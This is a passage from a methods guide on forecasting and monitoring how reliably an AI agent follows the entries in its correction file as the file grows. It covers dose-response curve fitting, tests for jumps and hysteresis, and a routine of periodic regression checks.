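The lower curve crosses 50% at about 51 entries and then gains less than 5 points, however long the file becomes. An agent at that ceiling still fails in 9 of every 20 applicable cases, so the behaviour never becomes reliable. Such ceilings are plausible. In Zhou and colleagues' coding tests, average compliance was only 55.0% with every rule in view, though that average covers many different rules. A forecast should therefore state the rate the user needs, such as 90%, and the dose at which the curve reaches it.

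Sometimes the correct forecast is that the curve will never reach the required level. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) estimates when abilities appear during a model's training, using a curve with a floor and a ceiling. It refits the curve to resampled data and marks a crossing as "censored" if the fitted ceiling stays below the required level. A maintainer can resample the sessions in the same way, refit the curve 1,000 times and report how many fits never reach 90%.

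A fitted value at the edge of its permitted range is another warning sign. In one of Kowalyshyn and colleagues' fits, the baseline log-odds came out at exactly −15.00, the lowest value the search allowed. They acknowledge that this may have biased their estimates. When this happens in a forecast, the crossover depends partly on the limits chosen for the search.

### Testing a smooth curve against a jump

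The simplest model of a jump has three numbers: a low rate, a high rate, and the dose at which the rate switches between them. The maintainer can fit this model and the smooth curve to the same readings, then see which better predicts the results at new doses.

How well a curve fits the existing readings is a poor guide to how well it forecasts later ones, as the average errors from Arora and colleagues' test on artificial text show.

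| Curve | Fitted to all the points | Fitted to the first 5%, tested on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |

The Bayesian curve made the best forecasts, although it fitted the full data slightly worse than the others. The logistic curve fitted most closely, but its forecasting error was 65% larger than the Bayesian curve's. Kowalyshyn and colleagues compared their own models with AIC and BIC, two scores that discourage needless complexity by penalising extra fitted numbers. Both scores use the same data as the fit, so they can't replace a test on new doses.

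Suppose a behaviour occurs in 2 of 40 sessions when the file has 8 entries and in 37 of 40 when it has 16. A smooth curve in which each entry adds the same amount of evidence predicts a rate of about 45% at 12 entries. A jump model predicts 5% if the jump comes after 12 entries and 92.5% if it comes before. If the behaviour then occurs in 18 of 40 sessions with 12 entries, the likelihood formula above gives −28 for the smooth curve and −55 for the better jump prediction. Scores closer to 0 are better, so this is strong evidence against a single jump.

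If the behaviour occurs in 38 of the 40 sessions instead, the change happened between 8 and 12 entries. The next step is to add entries 9 to 12 one at a time and keep the results for each task separate. A single powerful entry could still cause a jump, so it's worth repeating the test with that entry first.

### Removing the entries again

To test for two stable states, the maintainer deletes the entries in reverse order and measures the behaviour at the same doses as before. One copy of the agent keeps its notes and session history throughout, while another starts every session without them. The second copy should behave the same at each dose whether entries are being added or deleted, apart from chance variation.

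*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure the gap between the two curves. The study gave agents an artificial mood, varied how it carried over between turns, and measured the area between the mood's decline and its recovery. The area was 0 with no carry-over, 4.36 with simple persistence and 21.19 with the strongest inertia. For a correction file, the equivalent is the average difference between the curves. If the rates are 10%, 30% and 60% as the dose rises, and 40%, 70% and 80% at the same doses as it falls, the average gap is 30 percentage points.

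The gap in the fresh copy shows how large a gap chance alone could produce. This baseline is necessary because Kaplanski found that even undisturbed runs often ended differently. A larger gap in the copy with records doesn't prove that there are two stable states, because old records may take time to disappear. Running more sessions at each dose helps separate these explanations, since a gap caused by lingering records should shrink.

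Tallam's experiment suggests that when an agent follows its current file unusually poorly after an edit, old records are a likely cause. After the original self-description was restored, the agent scored 3.6 for matching its current description, compared with 7.0 in the other conditions.

Clearing those records requires knowing which ones the entry influenced. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines, for any message, the set of later outputs that the model produced with that message in its context. In one example, the first message in a chat was in context for four later replies, so deleting only that message would leave all four in place. If each note the agent saves is labelled with the current version of the correction file, the notes written with the entry in context can be found later.

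### How forecasts fail

| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No movement at low doses | Counts stay at or near zero | Give no crossover, and test a much larger dose in a copy |
| New model version | Rates change although the file hasn't | Measure again at two or more doses |
| Reworded entries | Old and new wording give different rates at the same dose | Fit a separate curve to the new wording |
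| Entries of unequal weight | Sets of the same size differ by more than chance | Remove entries one at a time |
| Crowded file | The rate levels off early, but rises without the unrelated entries | Shorten the file |
| Feedback from the agent's records | Results drift with the same file, or differ between fresh and continuing sessions | Clear the records and repeat |

A new model version can change the starting log-odds, b, or the strength of each entry, γ. In the example, lowering b to −8 moves the crossover to 64 entries, as before, while halving γ moves it to 144. Both changes give log-odds of −4 at 16 entries, so you can't distinguish them from a single measurement there. At 36 entries, the first gives a rate of 12% and the second 5%.

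Repeating an entry word for word is a special case of unequal weight. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on questions, each followed by up to 1,000 copies of a statement asserting a different answer. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the model, its output probabilities approach a limit as the number of copies grows. That limit may fall short of the point where the answer changes or lie beyond it, so some answers change quickly and others never do. The log-odds formula has no such limit because each further entry always adds something. A curve fitted to different entries therefore can't predict the effect of pasting the same entry again.

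### Whether anyone has made such a forecast

No 2026 study appears to have used data from low doses to predict a crossover in a language model and then confirmed it at higher doses. Arora and colleagues' forecasts came closest, but they date from 2024 and used toy models. Bigelow and colleagues predicted crossovers at held-out steering strengths, but they had data from neighbouring strengths across the whole range of doses.

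In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a forecaster to predict how a change to a prompt would affect a model before the changed prompt was run. The forecaster reads one of the model's answers, along with its reasoning, and predicts how much less often the model would give that answer if part of the prompt were missing. To create the training data, the researchers ran each prompt 10 times as written and 10 times without each part. The forecaster was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text, and used less than 1/10,000 of their estimated computation.

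This approach could eventually show which entries in a file matter, but the study covered arithmetic, fact-checking and logic problems, and the forecaster predicted the effect of removing text rather than adding it. It also started as a copy of the model it predicted, which isn't possible with a model whose weights are private.

Hu and colleagues used a model's internal activations to predict whether repetition would change an answer, with average accuracy between 80% and 86%. They made each prediction from a prompt that already contained the number of copies being tested, so they weren't forecasting the effect from fewer copies. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when one outcome is much more common. For one model and setting, the published scores (96.1% accuracy and an F1 score of 98.0) imply that more than 90% of cases had the same outcome, so always guessing that outcome would have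 been nearly as accurate.

*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecasts a different quantity, a model's internal activations while answering, before the model produces its first token. Using activations from the older Qwen2.5 to forecast those of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 retained most of the accuracy. An open model may one day help forecast another model's behaviour this way, but the paper doesn't vary the dose.

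### A routine for maintaining a file

A full dose series is too expensive to repeat after every edit. A small fixed test can show when one is needed.

For each behaviour whose failure would cause serious problems, the file's maintainer can choose ten tasks where the relevant entry applies, including some that share no wording with it, and three where the behaviour would be wrong. The maintainer then runs each task four times in fresh sessions after every model change and every addition to the file, including additions about other subjects. The tasks and settings stay the same, and the maintainer records the file version, the model version and the result for every task.

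Before each run, write down the expected rate p for the ten applicable tasks, using the fitted curve or, if there isn't one, earlier runs. The expected count over 40 sessions is 40p, and the normal range is 40p ± 2√(40p(1 − p)). At an expected rate of 50%, this is about 14 to 26 occurrences. If the count is outside the range, repeat all 40 sessions, and investigate if the second count is outside on the same side. Investigating after a single result would cause a false alarm in about 5% of checks, which gives about a 64% chance of at least one in 20 checks. Requiring two results reduces the false alarm rate to well under 1% of checks.

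The total can stay the same while individual tasks change. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) found that irrelevant text before benchmark questions hardly affected overall accuracy but reversed the results on a small share of questions, improving some and worsening others. The affected questions were mostly different for each model. A task that goes from 4 out of 4 to 0 out of 4, or the reverse, should therefore get another 20 sessions. If the rate is steady at 50%, a swing that large happens by chance only once in 128 comparisons. A task where the behaviour would be wrong should also be repeated if the behaviour appears in any of the three.

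After a model change, you can check whether the old curve still holds with just two doses, by running the test on the current file and on a copy with half of the relevant entries replaced by neutral text. If the curve doesn't hold, you need a new dose series for the forecast, because results from the old model no longer apply.

With 40 sessions, this routine detects large changes much better than small ones. If compliance falls from 90% to 80%, a check will trigger an investigation only about a third of the time. With 160 sessions, it would do so about nine times in ten. If even one failure would be unacceptable, a hook that blocks the action is the better choice, because no number of test sessions is enough.
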